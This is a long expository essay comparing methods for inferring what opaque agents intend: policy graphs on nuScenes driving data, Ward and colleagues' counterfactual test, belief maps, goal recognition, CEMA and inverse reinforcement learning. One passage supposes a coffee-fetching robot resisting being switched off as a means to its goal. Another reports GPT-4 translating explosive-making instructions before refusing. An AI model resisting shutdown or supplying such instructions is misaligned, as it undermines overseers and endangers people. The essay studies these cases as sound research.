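In the daytime recordings, the car intends to ignore a stop sign 3.6% of the time and to brake or stop for one 2.6% of the time. These percentages measure time, and a single lawful stop can include frames of both kinds, so they don't necessarily show that the expert drivers broke the law more often than they obeyed it. A driver may coast towards the sign before braking, then accelerate after stopping while the sign is still in front. The definition treats those frames as ignoring the sign because the car is moving near it without braking.

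Montese and colleagues interpret the expected intention of 83.6% at crosswalks to mean that the driver fails to slow down or stop in the other 16.4% of cases. They suggest that the driver may have steered around pedestrians or followed a police officer's directions. But the 83.6% excludes every state in which the chance of braking or stopping was below 50%, and these are the states where a failure to yield is most likely. P(a_d | s ∈ S_d) is a better measure of how often drivers brake for pedestrians because it includes all the opportunities. It is still a rate per frame, so an auditor would also have to group the frames into encounters.

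The same value, 83.6%, also appears for stopping at stop signs and at traffic lights. The three desires could have the same score by coincidence, but the repetition may be a copying error.

### Rain, darkness and missing stop signs

To see whether visibility affected the driving, Montese and colleagues built separate graphs for day, night, rain and dry weather. They report results for stop signs and found a striking difference at night.

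| Measure | Day | Night | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake or stop: attributed intention probability | 2.6% | 0 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Brake or stop: expected intention | 83.6% | – | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Ignore: attributed intention probability | 3.6% | 0 | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Ignore: expected intention | 90.1% | – | 90.1% | 89.5% |

Rain made almost no difference. At night, the car never intended to stop for a stop sign or to ignore one. Montese and colleagues suggest this may be due to limitations of the car's visual system, errors in the dataset's labels, or a choice of night-time routes without stop signs.

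By definition, at least one of the two desires reaches the threshold whenever a car is moving near a stop sign with no relevant traffic light, so the night graph must contain practically no such states. The difference therefore cannot come from how people drove at stop signs in the dark. The car's vision cannot explain it either, because people were driving and the stop signs come from the dataset's map.

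Location is the most likely explanation. The night sample is small and comes mostly from Singapore. *DualCross* (2023), which uses the same dataset, divides the 850 annotated scenes into 751 by day and 99 by night, and lists 467 of the 850 as coming from Boston. The split in *PreSight* (2024) implies that at least 66 of the 99 night scenes come from Singapore. Boston therefore provides 55% of all the scenes but at most a third of those at night.

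The small number of night scenes is unlikely to explain why none of them show the car ignoring a stop sign. If the car ignored stop signs as often at night as in the day, the 99 night scenes would contain about 140 frames of it doing so. Those frames would come in clusters, one for each sign, but finding none still suggests that the night routes differed from the day routes. Plotting the night routes on the map would test this. Until that is done, the comparison is evidence of an imbalance in the dataset, not of an effect of darkness on driving.

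The results are also limited because the graph does not include the colours of traffic lights. Montese and colleagues suggest that the car's failures to stop mostly occurred at green lights, which is plausible but impossible to check with this graph. Fong and colleagues describe OpenLane-V2, a newer extension of nuScenes that adds the current status of traffic lights. With this data, an investigator could define the desire for red lights only and repeat the analysis.

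### A sudden stop that no goal explains

Montese and colleagues also examined a single scene in detail. The car joins a main road and starts moving into a lane on its left. As it finishes changing lanes, another car cuts in from the far left without signalling. The driver brakes almost to a halt, waits for the situation to settle, then drives on.

At frame 14, before the incident, the intention value for lane keeping is 0.993. By frame 20, when the car has nearly stopped on the lane divider, that value has fallen below the threshold and the value for changing to the right-hand lane is 0.589. The plot thus shows that something unusual has happened. It also helped the researchers find a fault in the data. The intention to change lanes to the left appeared later than the manoeuvre itself, and they traced the delay to a section of lane divider missing from the map.

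The explanation for braking at frame 20 is much less useful. According to the algorithm, braking furthers a lane change to the left, with a 20% probability of raising the intention value by 0.008. Turning right while accelerating, which the driver did not do, would have had a 20% probability of raising the value for a change to the right by 0.411. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the algorithm's rule that only desires at or above the threshold can explain an action, since the only intention reported for frame 20 is the change to the right.

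Anyone watching the scene would say that the driver braked to avoid a collision. That goal was not on the list, so the algorithm attributed the braking to one that was. Montese and colleagues recognise the omission and propose adding desires for emergency braking and avoiding obstacles. A reader could easily spot this error because the right explanation was obvious from the scene, but might have accepted a wrong explanation of a less familiar agent.

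## Whether a likely outcome is an intended one

The explanation of the driver's sudden stop was wrong because the list of goals was incomplete. A complete list would leave a deeper problem, because the method infers what an agent intends from what it will probably do. The inference runs as follows:

1. From its present state, the agent will probably bring about d.
2. d is something an agent could want.
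3. Therefore, the agent intends d.

The first premise comes from the graph, and the second from the explainee, who proposed d as a desire. The conclusion needs a third premise, that an agent likely to bring about something desirable is acting in order to bring it about. This is often a sensible assumption. Delivering soup takes a long series of steps that a cook acting at random seldom completes, so a cook that keeps delivering soup probably has a goal closely connected with soup. But the delivery might be a side effect of pursuing that goal, or a step towards it, rather than the goal itself.

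On its way from A through B to the door, the parcel robot may move back from B to A, or it may go to charge, which ends the run. Its intention value for delivery is 0.639 at A and 0.799 at B.

### Mud in the corridor

Suppose the corridor at B is always muddy, and an explainee who has noticed the robot's dirty wheels proposes a desire to drive through mud. The robot fulfils this desire by driving forward at B, so it is the same as the earlier desire ⟨{B}, forward⟩ and has a value of 0.72 at A. With a threshold of C = 0.7, the robot at A counts as intending to drive through mud but not as intending to deliver its parcel.

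The "why" algorithm does no better. Driving forward from A raises the value for mud by 0.18, from 0.72 to 0.90, but the value for delivery by only 0.16. Even with a threshold low enough for both desires to count, mud looks like the better explanation. Different probabilities would not change the ranking at A, because every route to the door goes through the mud. Comparing the robot with one that acts at random would not help either, because a robot that is good at delivering parcels also gets muddy more often than a random one.

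The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished results that people intend from results they merely foresee. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces Bratman's best-known example, about two wartime pilots, to earlier cases by Elizabeth Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett. Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions factory and expects the explosion to kill children in the school next door. Terror Bomber attacks to kill the children, hoping to frighten the enemy into surrender. Both pilots are equally likely to kill the children, but only Terror Bomber intends to.

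*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises Bratman's view, which distinguishes intentions from expected side effects by their role in planning. An agent that intends an outcome has to work out how to achieve it and keep track of whether its attempts are succeeding. The intention also restricts which other intentions the agent can adopt. Expected side effects need not do any of this. If the school closes the day before the raid, Terror Bomber has to find a new plan, while Strategic Bomber can fly as arranged.

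If a caretaker dried the corridor, a robot that wanted mud would look for it elsewhere, while one that wanted to deliver its parcel would drive through as before. We could tell which the robot wanted from recordings if they included dry days and the predicates recorded whether there was mud. If the corridor was muddy in every run, the graph contains no evidence either way.

### Half-hearted or unlucky

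An intention value also reflects both the agent's choices and chance events. Suppose a second robot always drives forward and always drops its parcel at the door, but breaks down on 20% of its trips from B, which ends the run. Its intention value at B is 0.80, almost the same as the first robot's 0.799. But the first robot fails only when it goes to charge, and the second only when it breaks down. Most people would say that the second robot fully intends to deliver and the first does not.

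Montese's potential intention, the best value attainable if the agent chose every action for the sake of the desire, separates these two influences. In the notation used for intention values, we can write it as

PI_d(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) × PI_d(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states, and performing a_d in S_d counts as 1.

| Robot | Intention value at B | Potential intention at B | Value ÷ potential |
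|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 0.799 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Prone to breakdowns | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |

The hesitant robot could reach 1 by never going to charge, but no choice of actions would protect the other robot from breakdowns. Montese's proposal is part of ongoing work and has no results yet.

Other researchers have defined intention using the same maximum. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment shows evidence of intending to reach a set of states if no available policy would be more likely to reach them. This test is so strict that a robot that hesitated once in a thousand trips would fail it. Instead of an all-or-nothing test, *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) uses an *intention-quotient*, which measures how close the agent's policy is to the best one for reaching the goal. The worst policy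 for either robot is to go and charge straight away, which gives it no chance of delivering. On a scale from the worst policy to the best, the quotients at B therefore match the last column of the table.

The 2023 paper also considers the agent's *scope of agency*, the difference between the best and worst policies' chances of reaching the goal. If the scope is very small, the agent's choices hardly affect whether the goal is reached, so any verdict about its intentions is weak. The paper's method gives more weight to states where the scope is large when it combines the quotients from a whole run.

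This is a serious restriction for anyone who has only recordings. The second robot takes the same action every time it is in a given state, so a graph of its behaviour contains no alternatives. The best and worst recorded policies are the same, and the scope of agency on the graph is zero. The robot's intention value therefore equals its potential for every desire, so we learn nothing from comparing them. To use potential intention here, an investigator would need to know from another source what would happen if the robot acted differently.

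Even a full model of the building wouldn't show whether the robot intends to get muddy. A robot that always drives forward along the only corridor maximises both its chance of delivering the parcel and its chance of getting muddy. Potential intention shows how much of a shortfall is due to the agent, but it doesn't show which of the outcomes the agent reaches are ones it was trying to achieve.

### Steps, goals and priorities

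The robot gets to the door by driving down the corridor, so it seems right to say that it intends to drive down the corridor. But if the corridor is always muddy, "drive down the corridor" and "drive through mud" are the same desire, ⟨{B}, forward⟩, and must have the same value in every state, at every threshold. No calculation that starts from the pair ⟨S_d, a_d⟩ can therefore distinguish driving down the corridor, which is a means to the robot's goal, from driving through mud, which is a side effect.

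Even when a step and a goal have different values, the graph does not show that the agent takes the step for the sake of the goal. The graph may also omit the goal. In the cramped kitchen, one of the two cooks that learned from scratch fills the pot and never serves. Since only an agent's own actions can fulfil its desires, this cook's value for serving soup is zero. The method would report that the cook intends to add onions but could not identify serving as the reason, although the cook received its training reward only when its partner delivered the soup.

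An agent may also pursue several goals at once. Montese plans to map which of an agent's intentions are independent, which conflict and which help each other. HPAI-BSC, the Barcelona research group behind the method, acknowledges on its page about the ladder of intentions that when an intention has several parts, it can be hard to identify which part led to a particular action.

Intention values are a poor guide to an agent's priorities. Suppose the hesitant robot goes to charge whenever its battery is low and delivers its parcel otherwise. Charging then has absolute priority, because the robot gives up the delivery whenever the two conflict. But its battery is usually full enough, so at B the value for delivery is 0.80 and the value for charging only 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot counts as intending to deliver and not as intending to charge. The values measure how often the robot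 pursues each goal, which depends on how often the battery runs low.

### What if the outcome were certain anyway?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by the reasons for a choice. Suppose an agent chooses action a over an alternative. It intends outcome o if the alternative would have been at least as good for it with o guaranteed. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to collect the insurance, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to burn the garage if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

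The same test distinguishes the robot's goal from the mud. Suppose that a delivery is worth 10 to the robot, that driving down the corridor uses battery power, which subtracts 1, and that the drive always succeeds. Driving is worth 9, and staying put is worth 0. We guarantee one outcome at a time and recalculate the value of staying put.

| Guaranteed outcome | Value of staying put | As good as driving (9)? | Does the robot intend it? |
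|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel is delivered | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The robot is at the door | 10 | Yes | Yes, as a means |
| The robot's wheels are muddy | 0 | No | No |

Ward and colleagues make two refinements. The first covers people who act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would persuade her. Guaranteeing one outcome at a time would therefore suggest that she intended none of them. Under the definition, an investigator can instead guarantee a set of outcomes together, but the set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would do. This requirement excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives.

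The second refinement covers chance. For example, a spy might send false signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters the minefield anyway, the spy wanted this outcome but did not intentionally cause it. The definition therefore applies to particular *settings*, each of which fixes everything otherwise left to chance.

The formal version uses a causal model with three kinds of variable: the agent's decision, its utility (how good the result is for it) and everything else. Let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative that it could have followed, and U its total utility. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in setting e if:

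1. O is part of a set of variables Y, possibly O itself. Each variable in Y has its own set of settings, and for the variables in O these sets include e.
2. E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed]. Here "fixed" means that, in the chosen settings, each variable in Y takes the value it would have had under π.
3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the inequality.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. In the robot's model, mud affects nothing the robot values, so no such path runs through the mud. They also prove that an agent cannot intend an outcome it believes it cannot influence, however likely that outcome is.

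The definition does not require success to be likely. A robot that broke down on 99 trips out of 100 could still intend to deliver its parcel, if driving took little enough effort to be worth trying. But its intention value would be about 0.01, which is below any sensible threshold for attributing the intention to it.

The means to an intended outcome also count as intended. For a robot that fetches coffee, these include getting the beans, working the espresso machine and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. Counting means as intended matters for safety because an observer may propose "fetch coffee" as a desire without thinking to propose "resist being switched off".

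### What the test needs

Intention in this sense depends on the agent's beliefs. In an example from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not intend to kill him by running him over, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle. An observer of an opaque agent cannot inspect its beliefs.

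Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition based on behaviour. An investigator guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent's policy changes. If the policy changes, and guaranteeing a smaller set of outcomes would not have changed it, the agent intended the outcome. This definition uses neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility. Ward and colleagues prove that it agrees with the first definition if the agent always adapts optimally to changes in its environment and changes its policy only when the new policy is strictly better for it.

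The test needs several things that ordinary recordings do not provide:

- *An intervention.* Somebody has to guarantee the outcome, for example by delivering the parcel before the robot sets off. HPAI-BSC raises almost the same question on the project page for intention-aware policy graphs, asking whether a cook would stop making pasta on hearing that a friend was bringing take-out. The intention value does not answer it, because it describes only what happens when nobody calls.
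- *An agent that notices and adapts.* If the robot cannot detect that its parcel has already arrived, it will keep driving, and the investigator will wrongly conclude that it did not intend to deliver.
- *A shared causal model.* The investigator and the agent must divide the world into the same variables and agree on how these affect one another.
- *A search for the smallest set of outcomes.* Ward and colleagues concede that checking every combination is not feasible in practice.

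Recordings occasionally contain something like an intervention. For example, a colleague may have carried the parcel to the door on some days. But if the colleague did so because the robot was faulty, the robot might have stayed put because of the fault.

The behavioural test can also attribute intention too readily if the agent does not adapt optimally. A thermostat turns off the heater when sunshine warms the room, so by this test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it fits systems better the more closely they resemble rational agents.

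### A coin, a banana and an explosive

Ward and colleagues first applied their behavioural test to published experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right of the level. An agent trained on this version kept running to the end of the level even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it. Since its behaviour did not change when the coin was almost guaranteed, Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin, or at least that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for running to the end. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin.

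In a policy graph built from the standard levels alone, the first agent would have a high intention value for collecting the coin, because an agent that reaches the end of those levels also gets the coin. Moving the coin exposed a difference that more recordings of the standard game could not have shown.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4, using changes in the prompt as interventions. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 advised calling for emergency help and warned against self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. They take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help.

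In another demonstration, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" and, once the user had said it, towards "banana". By the test, it intended the user to say "monkey" as the means and "banana" as the end.

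In the last demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because its behaviour changed once the user had that knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, teaching the user may have been intentional.

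The added sentence was meant only to guarantee an outcome, but it also gave GPT-4 information. Physical interventions can fail in the same way. If an investigator leaves a duplicate parcel at the door and the robot stays away, the robot may be doing so because the delivery has been made or because the parcel is blocking the door. The GPT-4 demonstrations used individual conversations with a model that newer models have long since surpassed, so they illustrate how to apply the definition but do not measure how often it gives the right answer.

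### Judging attributions by their usefulness

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do not claim to have found intentions inside their agents. In the 2024 preprint, they concede that attributing intentions to an opaque agent may not be entirely right formally, but argue that it is practical and that people do it constantly, so its burden "can be ignored". In the 2025 paper, they are more careful and replace this phrase with a standard for judging whether an attribution is useful, reliable and interpretable.

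In a related paper, *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness in the Age of Opaque Agents*, Gimenez-Abalos, Oliva-Felipe and colleagues (2024) state that AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions because they lack consciousness, but that treating them as if they did can help people understand and predict them. They are also unsure whether anyone can recognise an opaque agent's intentions from observation alone.

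This reply resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, and Montese cites his book of that name. Taking this stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict that it will protect its queen without knowing anything about its program. Dennett holds that a system we can reliably predict this way really has beliefs and desires, and that there is no further inner fact to discover. The Barcelona researchers adopt the practice, but the paper on trustworthiness rejects Dennett's conclusion.

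The reply gives the inference at the start of this section a new conclusion that is easier to support, namely that describing the agent as intending d is useful and reliable. How well this handles the hard cases depends on what the explainee wants to use the description for.

Attributing to the robot an intention to drive through the mud works if the explainee only wants a forecast, but fails if somebody wants to change the robot's behaviour. A cleaner who learns that the robot has a 72% chance of driving through the mud knows when to have a mop ready. A manager who believed that the robot was looking for mud might dry the corridor to keep it out, which would not work if the robot was delivering parcels. Dennett's stance would expose the error, because the two attributions lead to different predictions about a dry corridor. Expected intention, the method's measure of reliability, is supposed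 to show that an attribution meets the stance's standard, but it is a weaker test because it uses only the graph of the muddy corridor.

Ward and colleagues draw on work by Hal Ashton, who distinguishes direct intent from *indirect intent*, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. A person who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. An auditor assigning responsibility for harm might therefore want a method that counts such side effects. But indirect intent requires the person to foresee the result, and a policy graph contains no evidence of what the agent foresaw.

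The reply works better for the two robots that score 0.80. A customer has the same chance of getting a parcel from either robot, so the score is equally useful in both cases. An engineer also needs to know which robot to retrain and which to repair. Potential intention could show this if the engineer also knew the results of actions the robots never took.

Describing a means as intended needs less correction, since an agent that intends a goal usually also intends the steps needed to reach it. Saying that the robot intends to drive down the corridor is true and helps people keep out of its way. It becomes misleading only when the goal no longer requires that step, for instance when a shortcut opens and the robot stops using the corridor.

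Priorities are harder to accommodate. An explainee who is told that the robot at B intends to deliver its parcel will be right to expect a delivery 80% of the time. But the robot abandons the parcel whenever its battery is low, which may be when the explainee most needs to know what it will do.

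## Other methods that attribute goals, and what they assume

A policy graph cannot show which outcomes an agent is pursuing, partly because it starts with only recorded behaviour and a list of goals that someone has supplied. Other methods for attributing goals start with more than this.

| Method | What it must be given | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Intention-aware policy graph | Recordings, predicates, a list of goals | The chance that the agent fulfils each goal |
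| Belief map | Access to the agent during training | The future states behind the agent's estimates of reward |
| Goal recognition | Observed actions, a list of goals, a model of the world | The probability of each goal, given the actions |
| Simulated counterfactuals | A simulator and the agent's reward | The parts of the reward that an action improves |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The agent's policy, a model of the world, an assumption about how the agent plans | A reward that fits the behaviour |

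### Recording what an agent expects

Many reinforcement-learning agents learn *Q-values*. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, each step of experience adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value there. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ discounts later rewards. The result is a single number, from which we cannot tell what future the agent expects.

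Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, keep a second record during training, the *belief map* H(s, a). It lists every state and action and how often the agent expects to come to each, with later visits discounted. Its update rule is the same, except that a marker replaces the reward:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [1_{s,a} + γ × H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

The marker 1_{s,a} is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and a 0 everywhere else.

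Yau and colleagues prove that the two records stay consistent throughout training. If we multiply each entry of H(s, a) by the reward for that entry's state and action and add up the results, we get Q(s, a). This equality holds at the start because both records contain only zeros, and each update preserves it by mixing old and new entries in the same proportions in both records. The proof requires a reward that depends only on the state and action. It also requires both records to start at zero, so it does not cover deep Q-learning, where neural networks with random initial values replace the tables. Yau and colleagues report that the maps are still informative in deep Q-learning, but they consider the method best suited to small problems.

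The method was tested on two blackjack agents, one well trained and one that had learned from a small, fixed store of past hands. The second agent stopped drawing cards too early because, according to its belief map, it overestimated its chance of going bust.

### Can anyone recover these expectations later?

Yau and colleagues also argue that, in general, nobody can reconstruct such a map after training. In their example, an agent at a fork can go left or right, and neither move gives a reward. In the left room, its two actions give rewards of 2 and 1, and in the right room they give 1 and 2. Both moves at the fork therefore have a Q-value of 2, and someone who knows only that the fork is worth 2 cannot tell which room the agent expects to enter.

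This example depends on a tie, and an investigator with all the Q-values and a plan of the rooms could work out where each first move leads. But the conclusion also holds without ties. Suppose a blackjack agent gives drawing a card a Q-value of −0.3, where a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and every hand is won or lost. The agent may expect to go bust half the time and win 70% of the remaining hands, or to go bust 30% of the time and win half of the rest. An investigator who knew the true odds still could not tell which it expects, because the agent may have learned from unusual hands.

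The proof does not apply to policy graphs, which use observed transitions instead of Q-values. Recordings at the fork would show which way the agent goes, but not what it expected to happen. With a hand of 12 and an unlimited deck, a player who draws goes bust 31% of the time (on 4 of the 13 ranks), and a graph with enough data would contain roughly this figure whatever the agent believed. If the agent never draws on 12 because it wrongly expects to go bust half the time, the graph would show that it never draws, but not the expectation that caused this.

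Yau and colleagues found a similar gap in Cartpole, the pole-balancing task. The trained agent made the same movements every time it was run from one starting point, but its belief map was spread over many states. They suggest that the agent was uncertain because it saw its position only in coarse steps.

An expected outcome is not always an intended one, although Yau and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. The belief map of the parcel robot in the muddy corridor would include the mud, but multiplying the map by the reward would show that delivery contributes to the robot's Q-values and the mud does not. A policy graph cannot show this difference. An outside auditor could not use the belief map method, because somebody has to record the map during training.

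### Working back from actions to goals

*Goal recognition* starts with a list of possible goals and asks which of them best accounts for an agent's actions. Bayesian versions apply Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Goal recognisers treat a goal as more probable if an agent pursuing it would be likely to act as the observed agent does. An intention value instead measures how likely the agent is to achieve the goal. If a robot breaks down on 99 trips out of 100, its intention value for delivering its parcel is tiny, but a goal recogniser could still be almost certain that it is trying to deliver the parcel because it keeps setting off towards the door.

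*Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024) explains the output of a goal recogniser called Mirroring, which uses a planner, a program that finds the most efficient sequence of actions leading to a goal. For each goal, Mirroring joins the actions seen so far to the most efficient way of finishing from there, then compares this route with the most efficient route from the start. It gives the goal a higher probability when the detour is smaller.

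To explain the result, Alshehri and colleagues use the *weight of evidence*, a measure of how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. If goals g and g′ were equally probable beforehand, it is

woe(g / g′) = log [P(g | observations) / P(g′ | observations)].

In their example, an agent walks across a grid towards one of three goals. Its first few moves are consistent with all three goals. The next four are evidence against goal 1 and for goal 2, as shown below using natural logarithms.

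| Move | P(goal 2) | P(goal 1) | Weight of evidence so far | Added by this move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Second | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Fourth | – | – | 0.85 | 0.16 |

Alshehri and colleagues give 0.28 and 0.51 for the first two weights, probably because they used unrounded probabilities. The last column is not in their paper. In their method, the answer to "Why goal 2?" is the move with the highest weight, here the fourth. The answer to "Why not goal 1?" is the move with the lowest weight, here the first, along with what the agent would have done instead if goal 1 had been its goal, which is found with the planner.

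The weights in this calculation are running totals, because the two goals are equally probable only before the first of these moves. When evidence builds up steadily, the method therefore tends to select the latest move to answer "why" and the earliest to answer "why not". The first move contributed the most evidence against goal 1, but the fourth is still a reasonable answer to "Why goal 2?" because it also distinguishes goal 2 from goal 3.

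The same pattern appears in their first study, in which three annotators chose the most important moves in 15 scenarios from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The method's choices fully matched theirs on 11 of the "why" questions and 14 of the "why not" questions. In one scenario where the choices differed, the method had ranked the moves for the "why" question exactly from latest to earliest, so a move the annotators had chosen came last. But all three annotators preferred the method's explanations when they later compared the two explanations for each disputed scenario.

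In the second study, 65 people predicted a Sokoban player's goal with the recogniser's help. Those who also saw its explanations predicted better, and rated the recogniser as more reliable and safer. The third study had 280 participants, who judged where ships were heading and whether to send the Coast Guard to intercept them. The results were mixed:

- People who saw the recogniser's output without explanations predicted destinations less accurately than people with no help at all.
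- Full explanations, including what the ship would otherwise have done, brought a clear improvement over the bare output, but the advantage over no help was not statistically significant (p = 0.1).
- Decisions about the Coast Guard were equally accurate in all the groups.
- Explanations made people slower.

People who received the full explanations also trusted the recogniser more than those who saw only its output, but they made no better decisions about the Coast Guard.

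These explanations show why the recogniser inferred a particular goal, and they match the agent's reasons only if that inference is right. It can be right only if the agent's true goal is on the recogniser's list. The probabilities must add up to 1, so if the true goal is missing, the listed goals still share all the probability. Intention values, by contrast, can all be low, so the explainee can at least see that a goal may be missing.

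Goal recognition handles the muddy corridor better than intention values do. A robot that wants mud and a robot that wants to deliver would both drive forward from A, so the move's weight of evidence is zero, whereas the intention values favour mud. If the robot then continues to the door and drops its parcel, the evidence starts to favour delivery. Intention values don't depend on how the agent reached its present state, so they cannot reflect this evidence.

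### Simulating what else might have happened

Someone with a simulator can compare what follows an action with what follows if the agent does something else. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, do this for self-driving cars with a system called CEMA. To explain a lane change, CEMA:

1. goes back to a moment before the lane change;
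2. simulates 100 ways in which the traffic could have developed from there;
3. sorts the simulations by whether the car changes lanes; and
4. subtracts the average reward in one group from the average in the other, separately for each component of the reward, such as travel time or collisions.

CEMA takes the component with the largest difference as the purpose. Suppose the car takes an average of 12 seconds to reach its destination when it changes lanes and 15 when it does not, and nothing else differs. CEMA's explanation would be that the car changed lanes to get there sooner. To find a cause in the surroundings, CEMA fits a statistical model that predicts the lane change from the behaviour of the other cars. In one test, its explanation was that the car ahead was slower and braking.

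In four simulated scenarios, CEMA's explanations agreed with those of experts, and it still found the main causes in one scenario when Gyevnar and colleagues increased the number of vehicles to 20. The 200 people surveyed rated its explanations at least as highly as the best ones written by other people.

CEMA assumes that the investigator knows the agent's reward. This was true in these tests because the car's planner had a published list of reward components. Nobody has such a list for the human drivers whose sudden stop the policy graph failed to explain. An investigator could assume a reward that includes collisions, and CEMA would then probably find that braking prevented one. But it would find this for any driver who braked there, whatever the driver's reason, so any purpose it attributed would come from the investigator's assumption.

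The comparison also requires that the simulated car's choice be unrelated to how other traffic behaves. If the car mostly changes lanes when traffic is heavy, the two groups differ in traffic as well as in whether the car changed lanes, and the lane change could appear to add time when it saves time.

Montese objects that such methods assume a single goal, or only the most probable ones. This objection applies best to goal recognition. CEMA compares several parts of the reward at once, and a policy graph can attribute several intentions to the agent in one state, but neither explains how the agent ranks conflicting goals.

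### Inferring the reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour sensible, without needing a list of goals or a known reward. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and described the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is equally good.

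An algorithm therefore needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. This rule cannot identify the goal of a robot that always drives through the mud and always delivers its parcel. A reward for mud and a reward for delivery each involve only one state, and the robot's behaviour is optimal for both.

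The ambiguity matters less if the aim is only to copy the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert it learns from, measured by the expert's own reward, though it may not recover that reward. Successful imitation is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has identified the expert's goal.

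How much behaviour reveals depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the standard assumptions. An *optimal* agent always takes a best action, which reveals nothing about how much worse the others are. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often:

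P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

The larger β is, the more reliably the agent picks the best action. If the parcel robot at B drives forward 90% of the time and goes to charge 10% of the time, then β times the difference between the two Q-values is ln 9, or about 2.2. An observer can therefore infer from the robot's lapses how strongly it prefers driving forward. Skalse and Abate prove that, with unlimited data from a truly Boltzmann-rational agent, an investigator who knows how the world works can infer a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward does. The same holds for a related model in which the agent gives up some reward to act more randomly.

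This guarantee covers only the environment where the agent was observed. When the parcel robot drives forward from B, it reaches the door 80% of the time and falls back to A 20% of the time. Two quite different rewards could explain why it drives forward.

| Reward | For reaching the door | For falling back to A | Average for driving forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |

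As long as those probabilities hold, driving forward is worth the same under both rewards, so no amount of data from this corridor could distinguish them. If somebody repairs the floor so that the robot always reaches the door, driving forward becomes worth 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that after even a tiny change in how the environment responds, two rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well may rank policies in opposite orders. A change in how heavily the agent discounts the future can have the same effect.

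Similar problems arise when the investigator's assumptions are slightly wrong. An inference that assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent can tolerate a wrong value of β, but under all three standard assumptions, a small error in the transition probabilities or the discount rate can greatly change the inferred reward. A policy graph's transition probabilities are estimated from limited data, so inverse reinforcement learning on the graph would have no guarantee of accuracy. These worst-case results do not establish how often large errors occur.

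### Goals or mistakes?

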